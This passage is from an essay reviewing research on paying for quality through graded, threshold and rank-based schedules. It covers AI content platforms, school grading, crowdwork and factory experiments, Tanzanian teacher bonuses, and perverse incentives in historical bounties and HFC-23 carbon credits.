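A flat payment doesn't change which option earns the creator more, because she receives it either way. For example, a handmade item might earn 30 cents and cost 15 cents to make, while a generated one earns 20 cents on average and costs nothing to make. She keeps 15 cents by making the item by hand and 20 cents by generating it. A flat payment of 10 cents raises these to 25 and 30 cents, so she still generates.

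Before AI generation existed, flat pay could be the best policy, because creators who didn't make something by hand made nothing and received nothing. Suppose each item would bring in $1 if every creator took part, and its creator would keep 10 cents of that. If an item costs 60 cents to make and α is one half, Chaimanowong's formulas imply that only about 3 per cent of creators take part without flat pay. A flat payment of 48 cents raises this to 69 per cent, and raises the platform's profit per consumer from 15 to 42 cents. Where creators' share of revenue already covers their costs, no flat payment is needed.

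Once generation is available, he proposes a threshold schedule in which the platform pays w only for items whose revenue reaches a set level. Suppose the platform pays 10 cents for any item that earns at least 25 cents, and one generated item in five earns that much. The creator's handmade item qualifies, so she now keeps 25 cents if she works by hand. The payment adds only 2 cents on average to a generated item, for a total of 22 cents. She therefore switches to working by hand, although the platform looks only at revenue.

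The payment favours her because, unlike the AI model, she can make an item to suit a particular taste. A creator whose handmade item would earn less than 25 cents still gets no bonus for it, but generating one with AI now gives her a chance of a bonus, so the scheme pushes her further towards AI.

In the model, some content is always generated. If everybody worked by hand, the supply of each type would match demand, and every item would earn the same. A generated item, which takes no work, would then earn as much as one made by hand, so some creators would switch to generating. As more creators make a neglected type by hand, its revenue falls until they gain no more from working than from generating.

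The payment has to be worth its cost to the platform. In one of Chaimanowong's examples, half the consumers have tastes that the AI model serves poorly, and a handmade item costs 15 cents. If only 10 or 15 per cent of generated content falls in that half, the platform profits most by paying a little over 9 cents. At 20 per cent, it does best to pay nothing and let everyone generate content.

His simulations show modest gains. With a poorly trained AI model, a threshold payment raised the platform's profit by about 3 per cent. A slightly lower threshold brought in more revenue, but the extra payments used up most of the gain. When he retrained the AI model on the platform's own content over ten rounds, the best payment he tried raised total profit by about 8 per cent, partly because handmade content kept the AI model from drifting away from what consumers wanted.

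Chaimanowong also proves that, under certain conditions, a single fixed payment for items the AI model undersupplies earns the platform at least as much as any other scheme. One condition is that the platform's share of revenue does not exceed a limit, which is two thirds when α is one half, as in his simulations. He notes that large platforms typically take 30 to 45 per cent, which is well below the limit, but the platform in his simulations keeps 90 per cent. The proof therefore does not show that the simulated payments are the best available, although they do improve on paying nothing.

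The assumption that each creator posts only one item is more worrying. If one person could post 1,000 generated items, about 200 would qualify for the 10-cent payment, and he would collect $20 in bonuses for no work. The platform wouldn't pay for the other 800, but the threshold wouldn't stop him posting them. This is the same padding problem as in the bug bounty, and the platform would need a deposit, a quota or a fee to deal with it.

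The result also depends on the AI model being hard to steer. If a better prompt let creators easily aim at neglected tastes, generated items would qualify as often as handmade ones. Revenue must be hard to fake as well, since a creator whose item has earned 23 cents would profit from buying 2 cents' worth of false clicks to collect a 10-cent reward.

A large enough bonus can keep the model from reaching a stable state. When creators crowd into a neglected type to earn the bonus, the type's revenue drops just below the threshold and the bonus disappears. They then leave, the type's revenue recovers, and the bonus returns. Chaimanowong argues informally that ordinary variation in revenue would smooth out this cycle on a real platform.

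### When coarse grades are better

The schedules so far pay people directly. A school usually can't pay its students for learning, but it can decide how much to tell employers about them. In *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (Xiao, 2026), employers pay each graduate according to the quality they expect, given the information they have. Xiao asks what the school should reveal to maximize average quality.

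Suppose an able student has ability 10 and a weak student has ability 4, and reaching quality q costs a student q² divided by twice her ability. If the school publishes exact scores, each student improves until a little more quality would cost her more than it adds to her wage, so the able student stops at quality 10 and the weak one at quality 4.

If employers see only whether students reached a pass mark of 19, the able student can't stop at 10, because employers would assume that anyone who failed had learned nothing. Passing brings her a wage of 19 at a cost of 18.05, so it is barely worthwhile. The weak student gives up. If the pass mark is 7 and employers see exact scores above it, the weak student reaches 7 and the able one goes back to 10.

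| Total quality of a class of ten | Exact scores for everyone | Pass mark of 19, pass or fail only | Pass mark of 7, exact scores above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine able students, one weak | 94 | 171 | 97 |
| One able student, nine weak | 46 | 19 | 73 |

The strict pass mark works well for the able class but very badly for the weak one. It works for the able class because every student who passes scores exactly the pass mark. This bunching was a fault in the museum's threshold schedule, but here the school uses it to raise students' performance.

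Xiao proves that pass/fail grading is optimal if higher abilities are more common than lower ones throughout the range. Publishing exact scores only above a minimum is also optimal in that case, and for many other common distributions, including bell curves. When students of mid-range ability are rare enough, the best scheme involves chance, such as publishing detailed results for only some of those who pass.

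These results don't carry over easily to a museum, which can pay for quality directly and raise the rate if it wants more. They also depend on students being able to hit a chosen quality exactly. If luck affected exam results, an able student who aimed for 19 would sometimes fail after doing nearly all the work, and so might not try.

### Two levels of reputation

In *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, Qazi (2026) considers how many levels a reputation system needs. Qazi, who works at the investment firm Volt Capital, models networks in which independent providers supply services such as data storage or computing. The network audits each provider and records only a pass or a fail. A provider that fails loses a deposit and goes on probation at lower pay until it passes a set number of audits.

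To deter cheating, the penalty for failing the audit has to be at least as large as the gain from cheating divided by the increase in the chance of failing. Suppose a provider saves $20 by doing no work, and this makes her 50 percentage points more likely to fail. A penalty of $40 is enough to deter her. If she can save $5 by substituting slightly worse work, which makes her only 5 points more likely to fail, the penalty has to be at least $100. The smaller, subtler form of cheating needs the larger penalty. If a form of cheating doesn't raise the chance of failing, no penalty based on the audit can prevent it.

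Adding levels of probation can weaken deterrence. Suppose full pay is $10 higher than probation pay, money loses 5 per cent of its value for each period it is delayed, and honest providers fail 5 per cent of audits by mistake. With one level of probation, passing an audit is worth $10 to a provider at the bottom. With five equally paid levels, it is worth about $6.60, and with ten about $4, because a pass moves her only one step closer to full pay. Qazi proves that for any system with more than one probation level, some system with only full standing and one probation level deters cheating equally well and costs no more in rewards.

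Longer ladders can still make sense if an outside rule limits what providers on probation may earn. More importantly, the levels in this model represent a provider's history of passes and fails, not bands of quality, so the proof doesn't show that a museum needs only two prices for fossils.

### Cleaner measures and more gaming

Gans and Kominers (2026) show in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* that improving a measure to reduce gaming can backfire. Employers who set wages by a test score pay little for each point when they know that most of the variation in scores comes from coaching and tricks. If the test is partly improved, they trust it more and pay more for each point, including the points that people still get by gaming.

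The table below illustrates the argument with a simplified calculation that is not from the paper. It assumes that applicants differ as much in their talent for gaming as in real ability. Employers then trust the score according to how much of its variation reflects ability. Where a school fills a fixed number of seats by rank, the relevant measure is instead the number of points gaming adds relative to the typical spread of scores.

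| Points gained per unit of gaming | Employers' trust in each point | Reward for gaming when scores set wages | Reward for gaming when rank fills seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

As the test improves from 3 points to 1, the reward for gaming rises from 0.30 to 0.50 under wages. It falls only once ability accounts for more of the variation than gaming does. Under rank, the reward falls at every step, because the school has to fill its seats however little it trusts the scores. (The last two columns use different units, so only the direction of change is comparable.)

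Gans and Kominers prove both results in a fuller model. For someone who pays by score, a small improvement to a very bad measure may therefore be worse than none, and a large improvement is safer.

Splitting can also work when rewards depend on rank. AI arenas are public websites that rank models by users' votes between pairs of answers. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the concern that a developer can submit several near-copies of one model and benefit from luck in the votes. If two developers have equally good models and each submits one, each has a 50 per cent chance of coming first. If one of them submits three copies, and luck affects each copy separately, that developer's chance rises to 75 per cent with no improvement in quality.

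### When grading only moves money

Grading pay by quality can change what people make only if they can respond. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026), two creators of fixed quality, one high and one low, sell content on a platform. The platform also sells content generated by an AI model trained on their work.

Without payment for training data, the platform has to preserve the low-quality creator's sales, or she will leave and the platform will lose her data. If the platform must share its AI revenue with creators, she can cover her costs from that share alone. The platform then raises the price of creators' content, and she loses all her sales but stays and supplies data. Luo and colleagues find that this payment leaves both creators better off and consumers worse off.

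Weighting the payment by quality does not prevent this when both creators' work is equally useful for training relative to its quality. It only changes how the money is divided. Suppose one creator's quality is twice the other's and they share $90 of AI revenue. An equal split gives them $45 each, while a quality-weighted split gives the better creator $60 and the other $30. In the model, the cost of staying on the platform is also proportional to quality. If it is $50 for the better creator and $25 for the other, both still stay, and the low-quality creator still sells nothing.

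The weights matter more if the low-quality creator's work is also less useful for training. If each unit of her quality contributed only a quarter as much, her share of the same $90 would fall to $10. She would then leave, and the platform would lose her data. No one produces better work in either case, because creators in the model can't improve their work.

### A tournament with a minimum standard

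Reviewers can respond to incentives, but the quality of a review is hard to measure in isolation. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament for reviewers, used in building a test of 899 specialist questions for AI models. Two reviewers independently assessed each proposed question. Both received a base wage, and the one whose review scored higher also received a bonus if that score met a minimum standard.

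The minimum is meant to stop the two reviewers from agreeing to be lazy, since neither wins the bonus if both reviews are careless. Without it, one of the careless reviews would still win, and the reviewers could share the bonus.

Jin and colleagues show that a bonus makes careful work worthwhile if it exceeds the extra cost of care divided by the minimum amount by which care raises the chance of winning. If care costs a reviewer $12 and makes her at least 30 percentage points more likely to win, a bonus above $40 makes care worthwhile. Under a flat wage, she would bear the same $12 cost without earning any more.

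The divisor could be very small if one reviewer is much better than the other. The stronger reviewer may win without trying, and the weaker one may lose however hard she works, so neither has much reason to take care unless the bonus is very large. The minimum standard helps with the stronger reviewer only if she has to work to reach it.

Their records match the theory. In the first phase, which had flat pay, reviewers rejected or sent back 41 per cent of about 1,000 proposed questions. In the tournament phase, they rejected or sent back 58 per cent. The share of approved questions that later failed an audit fell from 8.7 to 3.4 per cent.

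But Jin and colleagues did not assign the two forms of pay at random, and they acknowledge that the reviewers or the questions may have changed between the phases. The tournament phase added regular audits, with a penalty for both reviewers when an approved question turned out to be flawed. That penalty could have made reviewers more careful, or just quicker to reject, even without the bonus. The proof also does not rule out collusion between reviewers who meet repeatedly, so the scheme relies on audits to deter it.

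## Experiments with paid workers and teachers

Unlike Jin and colleagues, some researchers have randomly assigned factory workers, online workers and teachers to different forms of pay, so a clear difference between their groups probably comes from the pay.

### Paying factory workers for output alone

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, tested Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction on 126 workers in five factories in Fujian, China. The workers did simple jobs such as packing alarms or fitting parts into clock modules. Managers counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5 per cent of the products and kept no record of who had made them, so workers risked little by being careless. The researchers hired inspectors to secretly check every item.

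A session usually lasted three days. After a first day under normal conditions, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every item above an hourly target, and the others received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. On the third day the two groups swapped. The target was on average 24 per cent above normal output, and the bonus was about 40 per cent of base pay.

Workers produced about 16 per cent more per hour with the bonus than with the encouraging letter. Hong and colleagues also estimate that the bonus raised the defect rate by 72 per cent. That figure is less reliable than it looks, because it comes from an analysis of the logarithm of the defect rate. About a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects, so the researchers had to add a tiny number to every record before taking logarithms. They report that the choice of number made no real difference,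 but the plain averages show a much smaller rise of a third, from 1.2 per cent of possible defects to 1.6 per cent.

Even by the larger estimate, the factories would end up with more good products. Suppose a worker finishes 1,000 items without the bonus, each with one possible defect, and makes 12 defects. Going by the plain averages, she would finish about 1,160 items with the bonus and make about 19 defects, so the factory would gain about 153 good items and 7 bad ones. That may be a fair exchange for wall clocks but perhaps not for burglar alarms, because one that fails could cost the firm far more than the price of an alarm. Each item also cost more in wages, since the bonus raised pay more than output, and Hong and colleagues did not study whether the scheme was profitable.

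The effect varied with how the factories normally paid. In the three that paid a fixed hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29 per cent and the defect rate by 97 per cent. In the two that already paid piece rates, output rose by only 3.7 per cent and the change in defects was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues (2018) emphasised this difference and attributed it to people on piece rates already having a reason to hurry, and so responding less to another one. However, the two groups worked in different factories on different tasks, so something other than base pay may have caused the difference.

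Whether managers can observe quality also seems to matter. Hossain and List had earlier offered a quantity bonus in one of the same factories, for tasks where managers could observe quality, and found no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues conclude that an employer who can't pay for quality should at least try to monitor it.

The encouraging letter cost almost nothing. On days when workers had only the letter, output was about 9 per cent higher than on the first day, with no significant change in defects. But every worker received some kind of letter after the first day, so the design can't separate the effect of the letter from that of practice. Hong and colleagues think practice was unimportant, because the workers already knew the jobs.

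### Paying proofreaders for quality, or just paying them more

Much of the evidence on paying for quality comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. In an early experiment there, Mason and Watts (2009) found that higher pay led people to do more tasks but not better work. According to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021), Mason and Watts suggested that workers judge what is fair by whatever they are offered, so higher pay soon seems no more than the work deserves.

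Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) got a different result in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*. They paid 1,000 people 50 cents each to proofread an article to which they had added 20 spelling mistakes. After each worker accepted the job, the researchers randomly assigned her one of three bonus rules: no bonus, an extra dollar for everyone, or an extra dollar for anyone who found at least 75 per cent of the typos that other workers found.

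| Bonus on top of 50 cents | Typos found, compared with no bonus | Average pay per worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $0.50 |
| $1 for everyone | 1.3 more | $1.50 |
| $1 for finding 75% of the typos others found | 1.3 more | $0.97 |

The threshold bonus and the unconditional dollar both improved the proofreading. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a payment the worker receives regardless of quality gives her no reason to take more care. Ho and colleagues suggest that even flat pay on Mechanical Turk always depends partly on quality, because a customer can reject bad work, in which case the worker earns nothing and her approval rating falls. She therefore faces a threshold schedule without knowing where the threshold is, and the more the job pays, the more she loses if the customer rejects her work.

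To test this, they promised half the workers their pay as long as they found at least one typo. The promise reduced the number of typos found by 1.5 among workers with no bonus and by 1.3 among those who got the unconditional dollar. It made no significant difference to workers on the threshold bonus, who already had a clear standard to meet.

So workers do seem to fear rejection, but this can't be the whole explanation. The reported differences imply that among workers with the promise, those who got the extra dollar still found about 1.5 more typos than those who did not. Perhaps many didn't trust the promise. They may also have been repaying a generous employer. Ho and colleagues looked for gratitude in a second experiment, in which 800 people were invited to say whether pairs of pictures were identical. A surprise bonus of $1 on top of 50 cents worked no better than an advertised payment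 of $1.50. That counts against an effect of surprise but doesn't rule out gratitude, since people can be grateful for good pay they knew about from the start.

In the picture task, tying pay to accuracy improved quality more than paying the same amount unconditionally. People who could earn $1 by getting 80 per cent of the pairs right did better than every other group, including those who received $1.50 regardless of their performance.

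### Where to set the threshold, and how much to pay

Ho and colleagues then varied the proofreading threshold for earning the bonus. Workers who had to find 25 per cent of the typos that others found caught 1.1 more typos than workers with no bonus, and those who had to find 75 per cent caught 1.2 more. When the bonus required 100 per cent, the gain was no longer statistically significant, possibly because some people gave up.

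Another group could earn the dollar by finding five typos. The article contained 20, so this was nearly the same requirement as 25 per cent, yet these workers found 1.9 fewer typos than the 25 per cent group. This is probably because workers did not know how many typos there were, so those who needed a quarter had to keep looking to be safe, while those who needed five could count them. The result resembles bunching, but the workers who needed five did not simply stop at the fifth, since they read as far into the article as the others. An employer who sets a low threshold may do better not to let workers know exactly when they have reached it.

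The size of the bonus mattered more than the exact threshold. A bonus of 5 cents had little or no effect, much like the one-point difference in annual rises at Kerr's insurance company. Over the range from no bonus to $1, a $1 increase was associated with about 1.4 more typos found, and most of the improvement came before the bonus reached $1.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Trying Out Bonus-Pay Theory on Unsupervised, Low-Skill Tasks* describes a related experiment by Kaynar and Siddiq (2022). They asked 500 Mechanical Turk workers to look for ten typos in a newspaper extract. Workers earned a base payment for finding at least 25 per cent of the typos and a bonus for finding at least 75 per cent. The researchers varied both amounts at random between 10 cents and $1. This is a tiered schedule, because even the base payment required some work. Many workers found no typos.

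| | Share earning a 10-cent bonus | Share earning a $1 bonus | Extra bonus money per additional worker who qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low base pay | 21% | 36% | $2.26 |
| Base pay of $1 | 34% | 37% | $11.20 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. With low base pay, raising the bonus from 10 cents to $1 adds $33.90 to the bonus bill for 100 workers and produces 15 more good proofreaders. The same increase with high base pay adds almost the same amount to the bill but produces only three more. Raising base pay helped nearly as much as raising the bonus, even though workers could collect the base payment for a much poorer performance. The percentages apply to the largest group of workers in the study. There were so many combinations of pay that few workers can have faced any one of them, so the percentages presumably come from a curve fitted to the results, which makes the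 three-point difference in particular very uncertain.

### Tasks that don't respond to effort

A bonus for quality can work only if trying harder produces better work. Ho and colleagues paid 220 people to copy out handwritten text and offered some of them a $1 bonus for getting 90 per cent of the words right. The bonus made no significant difference. People who weren't offered it already got 95 per cent right, so there was little room to improve.

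For the next, harder task, the researchers asked 400 people to transcribe short recordings of speakers with heavy accents. People without a bonus got only 75 per cent of the words right. Bonuses with thresholds of 80, 85 and 90 per cent did not help, apparently because offering people a dollar did not make the words easier to understand.

Ho and colleagues propose a way to predict whether bonuses will improve work before offering them. An employer can give the job to a few people at flat pay and see whether those who spend longer on it do better. In the proofreading task, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found, while in the two transcription tasks time and accuracy were unrelated. The method could mislead an employer if the people who take longer are better at the job, and four tasks are not many to base a rule on. But a pilot costs little compared with paying bonuses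 that don't improve the work.

### Bonuses, warnings and pay per face

Hettiachchi and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to draw a box around every face in photographs containing 1 to 14 faces. The researchers scored each box by how closely it overlapped the correct one, with 100 for a perfect match and zero for a missed face. The standard rate was 16 cents for a photograph with up to seven faces and 44 cents for one with more. Workers paid at this rate scored 73.7 on average.

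The researchers then introduced "visible gold", photographs for which they already had the right answer and which they marked as soon as the worker finished. These looked like ordinary items beforehand, like the sentinel tasks that Yin and colleagues propose, but here the worker saw her mistakes. The researchers warned one group that poor scores would shut them out of future tasks, and offered another a bonus of half the standard rate for staying above a set accuracy. The warned group scored 75.5 and the bonus group 74.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

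The warning achieved as much as the bonus without the extra cost. It was still an incentive, because workers who fell below the standard stood to lose future earnings. No group received the marking without either a warning or a bonus, so the study can't show whether the consequences mattered or whether people just learned from seeing their mistakes.

A later version with two bonus tiers scored 79.3. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the tiers, because this version also displayed each worker's running accuracy, gave more tests to people who failed one, and blocked those who kept failing. Blocking alone would tend to raise the average, since the worst workers contribute less.

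The least successful pay rule was the one closest to a proportional schedule. It promised 4 cents for every face that a worker boxed correctly, but guaranteed only a small base payment and added the rest afterwards as a bonus. For a photograph of 12 faces, most of the 48 cents would have come as a bonus. Unlike the standard rate, this schedule offered workers more for finding the last face in a crowd, yet the average score fell to 59.5, about 14 points below the standard rate. Hettiachchi and colleagues think that workers saw the low guaranteed payment and were unwilling to box the remaining faces on the promise of a bonus.

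These comparisons involve few people. The standard rate was tested on 24 workers, who could do as many photographs as they liked, so a few of them may account for much of the result. All the workers had also passed an earlier quality check, which probably excluded the people most likely to submit junk.

### Thresholds against ranks in Tanzanian schools

A well-known drawback of paying teachers for each pupil who reaches a proficiency threshold is that they gain most by concentrating on pupils just short of it, and nothing by helping those who will pass anyway or have no chance of passing. Paying by pupils' rank is finer-grained and should avoid this, since any pupil can move up a ranking.

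In *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs*, Mbiti, Romero and Schipper (2023) compared the two kinds of bonus in 180 public primary schools across Tanzania, with pupils in the first three grades. They randomly assigned 60 schools to each kind and left 60 without a bonus. Both kinds had the same budget per pupil, and the average bonus was about half a month's pay.

In the threshold schools, each subject had several thresholds, which in maths ran from recognising numbers up to multiplication, and a teacher earned money for every skill a pupil mastered. The payment for a skill was larger if fewer pupils passed it. For example, if the scheme set aside $1,000 for multiplication, each pass would earn $2 if 500 pupils passed, but $10 if only 100 did. In the rank schools, the researchers first tested the pupils and grouped those with similar scores. Teachers then earned more the higher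 their pupils finished within their own group, so a teacher with a weak class was at no disadvantage.

Pupils took a test that determined the bonuses, and a sample of them also took a similar test that did not affect the bonuses. The table gives the gains after two years relative to schools without bonuses, in standard deviations.

| | Payment by thresholds | Payment by rank |
|---|---|---|
| Test that determined the bonuses | 0.22 | 0.13 |
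| Test with no money attached | 0.095 | 0.041 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.22 would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. A gain of 0.041, which is too small to distinguish from zero, would barely move her. The tests had similar content, so Mbiti and colleagues attribute the gap between them mainly to pupils trying harder on the one that counted. If they are right, the lower row is a better guide to what pupils learned.

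Thresholds did better than ranks on both tests, but neither difference is conclusive. If the two schemes were equally good, a gap this large would arise about one time in ten on the paid test and one time in four on the unpaid test. The case for thresholds is stronger on cost. They require only one test a year and no records linking each pupil's results over time, and Mbiti and colleagues find them more cost-effective after counting the cost of running the scheme.

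When the researchers divided pupils into five groups by starting score, all five made similar gains under both schemes, including the highest and lowest. *Left Behind by Optimal Design* (2018), an earlier version of the study, reported suggestive evidence that payment by rank favoured the strongest pupils, the opposite of what theory predicts, but the later results do not support that finding. Schipper, Mbiti and Romero (2022) studied a cheaper phase of the Tanzanian programme and also found no consistent difference between pupils who started with high and low scores.

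Mbiti and colleagues set several thresholds, from number recognition to multiplication, so that nearly every pupil had one within reach. No school in the trial used a single threshold, like an ordinary pass mark, so the trial can't show how one would have affected the weakest pupils.

Payment by rank may also have been less effective because the bonuses were hard to predict. Teachers in both groups understood their scheme, but those paid by rank expected bonuses 18 per cent smaller than those paid by thresholds did. Results elsewhere are mixed. Mbiti and colleagues cite a Chinese trial in which a similar scheme raised maths scores more than other kinds of tournament did, and a Ugandan trial in which it affected only top students in schools with textbooks.

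### When plain higher pay did as well

Neither the factory bonus nor the proofreaders' unconditional dollar depended on quality, but only the factory bonus led to worse work. A factory worker could earn more with every extra clock, so each minute of care cost her money. A proofreader received her dollar once, for one article, and could not earn another by rushing. These trials therefore give little reason to fear a generous fixed payment for a whole job, and more reason to worry about a payment that rises with the number of units when nobody can trace a bad unit to the person who made it.

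When quality can be measured, the main advantage of a graded schedule may be that it costs less. The threshold bonus for proofreading cost 53 cents less per worker than giving everyone the dollar, with no loss of quality. All of that saving came from withholding the bonus from the roughly half of workers who missed the threshold, some of whom had presumably tried. The saving also excludes the cost of measurement. The rule compared each worker with others who had read the same article, so a publisher who would otherwise hire one proofreader would have to hire several, and the extra wages would soon exceed 53 cents.

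Neither the study by Hong and colleagues nor the one by Mbiti and colleagues included a group that received the same money with no conditions. The Tanzanian trial shows that two kinds of graded bonus can work better than no bonus, but an ordinary pay rise might have achieved some of the gain.

In all these experiments, workers could exploit the pay scheme only by neglecting quality. A proofreader could not earn more by adding typos to the article, and a clock worker gained nothing by breaking a finished clock in two. The trials are good evidence about carelessness, but not about workers splitting one piece of work into several or creating problems they are paid to fix.

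## Field evidence from bounties and credits for removing a harm

Someone who collects a bounty on snakes can earn more by breeding them. Researchers can hardly run trials that might spread pests or pollution, so the evidence on whether people produce a harm in order to be paid for removing it comes mostly from archives and company records. The quality of this evidence varies, and it is weakest for the most famous case.

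### Cobras, rats and wild pigs

According to the usual story, British officials in Delhi offered a bounty for dead cobras, and residents began to breed them. When the officials found out and stopped paying, the breeders released their snakes, leaving Delhi with more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert popularised the story in his 2001 book *Der Kobra-Effekt*, which gave the "cobra effect" its name.

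The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) calls the cobra bounty story apocryphal and notes that little historical evidence supports it. The most detailed check is *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by the Indian snake-rescue group Friends of Snakes Society. The group searched colonial newspapers and government archives and found no record from the period of anyone breeding cobras for a reward or being prosecuted for it. Most of the documents it found concern Madras, Bombay and Bengal, not Delhi.

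The rumour that people bred cobras for bounties was already circulating in the 1870s. In 1872 the Madras government began paying two annas for every venomous snake killed, and in a full year it paid £15,728 for more than 1.25 million snakes. In May 1873 it halved the reward and limited it to cobras. A newspaper mentioned an allegation that some people had bred cobras for the money, but added that the supply of wild snakes seemed endless. Four years later, the Bombay government argued that a higher reward would encourage breeding, but cited no cases. The Bombay Natural History Society told the same government in 1887 that breeding was "highly improbable", and its secretary knew of no cobra that had bred in captivity.

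The society thought the rumour came from people who collected snake eggs and hatched them to claim the reward on any venomous young. In that case, the government would have paid for some hatchlings that would have died anyway, but nobody would have bred more snakes.

Friends of Snakes Society concludes that the breeding almost certainly never happened. That is a little too strong, because breeders would have kept their business quiet and a search of surviving papers could miss them. Still, another case would be a better documented example of manufacture.

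The historian Michael Vann found an example in the French colonial archives. In 1902, officials in Hanoi feared that rats would bring bubonic plague from China, and the city's new sewers had given the rats an ideal home. The officials offered a bounty worth about a penny per rat. Vann told Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, that they asked for only the tails because they did not want thousands of dead rats at city hall.

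After about three months, officials noticed tailless rats outside the city, and then discovered farms where people were raising rats for the bounty. Vann told Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, that people cut off the tails to claim the bounty and let the rats go so that they could breed. Smugglers also brought rats to Hanoi from all over northern Vietnam. The farms are a case of manufacture. If officials had demanded the whole rat, nobody could have collected the money and released the animal, but the farms could have carried on, because a farmed rat looks like any other.

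The file that led Vann to the story lists daily kills, which rose from a few hundred to 20,114 on 12 June 1902 and eventually fell to zero. It can't show how many of those rats came from farms. The podcast Freakonomics attributes the listed kills to hired exterminators working before the bounty began, whereas Franceschini dates the bounty to April, when the list starts. In these interviews, Vann doesn't estimate how many rats were farmed.

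Officials do not seem to have tried any other way of paying. According to *The Story Behind Hanoi's Rat Massacre of 1902*, an article on the travel website Culture Trip, they abolished the bounty soon after they discovered the fraud. Vann says they decided that quarantine and burning the belongings of the sick worked better, although both angered the population.

In 2007 Fort Benning, a US Army post in Georgia, offered hunters $40 for the tail of each wild pig they killed there. Unlike in Hanoi, there was an estimate of the number of animals. Robert Holtfreter, a wildlife researcher at Auburn University, told Freakonomics that the post had about 1,000 pigs at the start. A year and a half later, hunters had claimed the bounty on more pigs than that, yet the population had grown.

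Some of the claims were implausible, such as 30 pigs killed on a sandy hill where the Army drove tanks. People at two local meat businesses had heard of others looking for tails from farm pigs. One owner said a piglet cost $5 or $10, so buying one just for its tail would have made a profit of at least $30. Handing in such tails is closer to padding than to manufacture, since it adds worthless claims but no wild pigs. The evidence is mostly hearsay, and the post's staff said they had no record of this happening.

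False claims could explain why the population didn't fall, but not why it grew. A drought was ending, which gave the pigs more to eat. The post also gave hunters cafeteria leftovers to use as bait, and the pigs that escaped ate well and bred. So the scheme probably did increase the number of pigs, but through the bait rather than through anyone breeding them for the bounty. The post ended the payments after spending about $125,000 over three years.

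### A waste gas worth more than the product

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which governments created under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, was a much larger scheme with better records. It let polluters in rich countries pay for emission cuts in poorer ones. A project earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent amount of another gas, that it kept out of the air. Whoever bought the credit could then emit one more tonne.

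About a third of all the credits went to projects at factories that made HCFC-22, a refrigerant. Making it also produces an unwanted gas, HFC-23, usually at 1.5 to 4 per cent of the refrigerant's weight. The CDM treated one tonne of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a factory received 11,700 credits for each tonne it destroyed.

Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* puts the cost of destroying HFC-23 at less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008. If a credit sold for €10, a factory would receive €117,000 for destroying a tonne of HFC-23 and spend less than €11,700 to do it.

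The cost could be even lower. In *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) report that the equipment cost about $13.6 million to install and $35,000 a year to run. One Chinese project expected 8.4 million credits a year, so the equipment would have cost about 24 cents per credit over the project's seven-year crediting period.

At a waste rate of 3 per cent, each tonne of refrigerant earned 351 credits, worth €3,510 at €10 a credit. The campaign group Carbon Market Watch calculated in *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010) that factories could make up to five times as much profit from the credits as from selling the refrigerant.

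The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) paid factories in proportion to the amount of gas they destroyed, so a factory gained nothing by burning its gas in smaller batches. But proportional payment does not prevent manufacture, and a factory could earn more by making extra gas and then destroying it.

Making extra HFC-23 and then burning it does harm even if none of the gas reaches the air, because the credits earned allow their buyers to emit carbon dioxide elsewhere. Suppose a factory could keep its HFC-23 waste down to 2 per cent but lets it rise to 3 per cent. For every 1,000 tonnes of refrigerant, it makes and burns an extra 10 tonnes of HFC-23. This earns it 117,000 extra credits, which allow the buyers to emit 117,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

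### How factories responded to the credit rules

The CDM's regulators foresaw some of this. From the third version of the rules, they capped each factory's yearly credits, based mainly on its records for 2001 to 2004. They multiplied its highest annual output of refrigerant by its lowest rate of waste or 3 per cent, whichever was lower. They also excluded factories that had operated for less than three years in that period. Munnings and colleagues therefore reject the popular belief that the scheme led companies to build new factories to earn credits.

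However, news of the scheme came out in 2003, while the factories were still setting their own ceilings. If a factory with 3 per cent waste raised its refrigerant production from its normal 15,000 tonnes a year to 20,000 in 2004, its ceiling would rise from about 5.3 million credits a year to 7 million. That one year of extra production could bring about 12 million more credits over seven years, worth over €120 million at €10 each. According to Munnings and colleagues, Michael Wara, who had questioned these projects since 2007, found evidence that factories increased their HFC-23 during this period.

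The ceilings also affected what factories did later. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not earn credits for it than in periods when they could. The CDM's rules seemed to be the main influence on how much refrigerant they made, and some factories sharply cut or stopped production once they could earn no more credits. In a critique of the World Bank's defence of the scheme, the campaign group EIA (2010) pointed out that several factories made exactly the amount of refrigerant eligible for credits each year, although their output had been lower or more variable before.

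Production bunches at the ceiling where the payments stop. Growing demand for refrigerant could explain why a factory produced more, but demand is unlikely to have run out at that ceiling every year.

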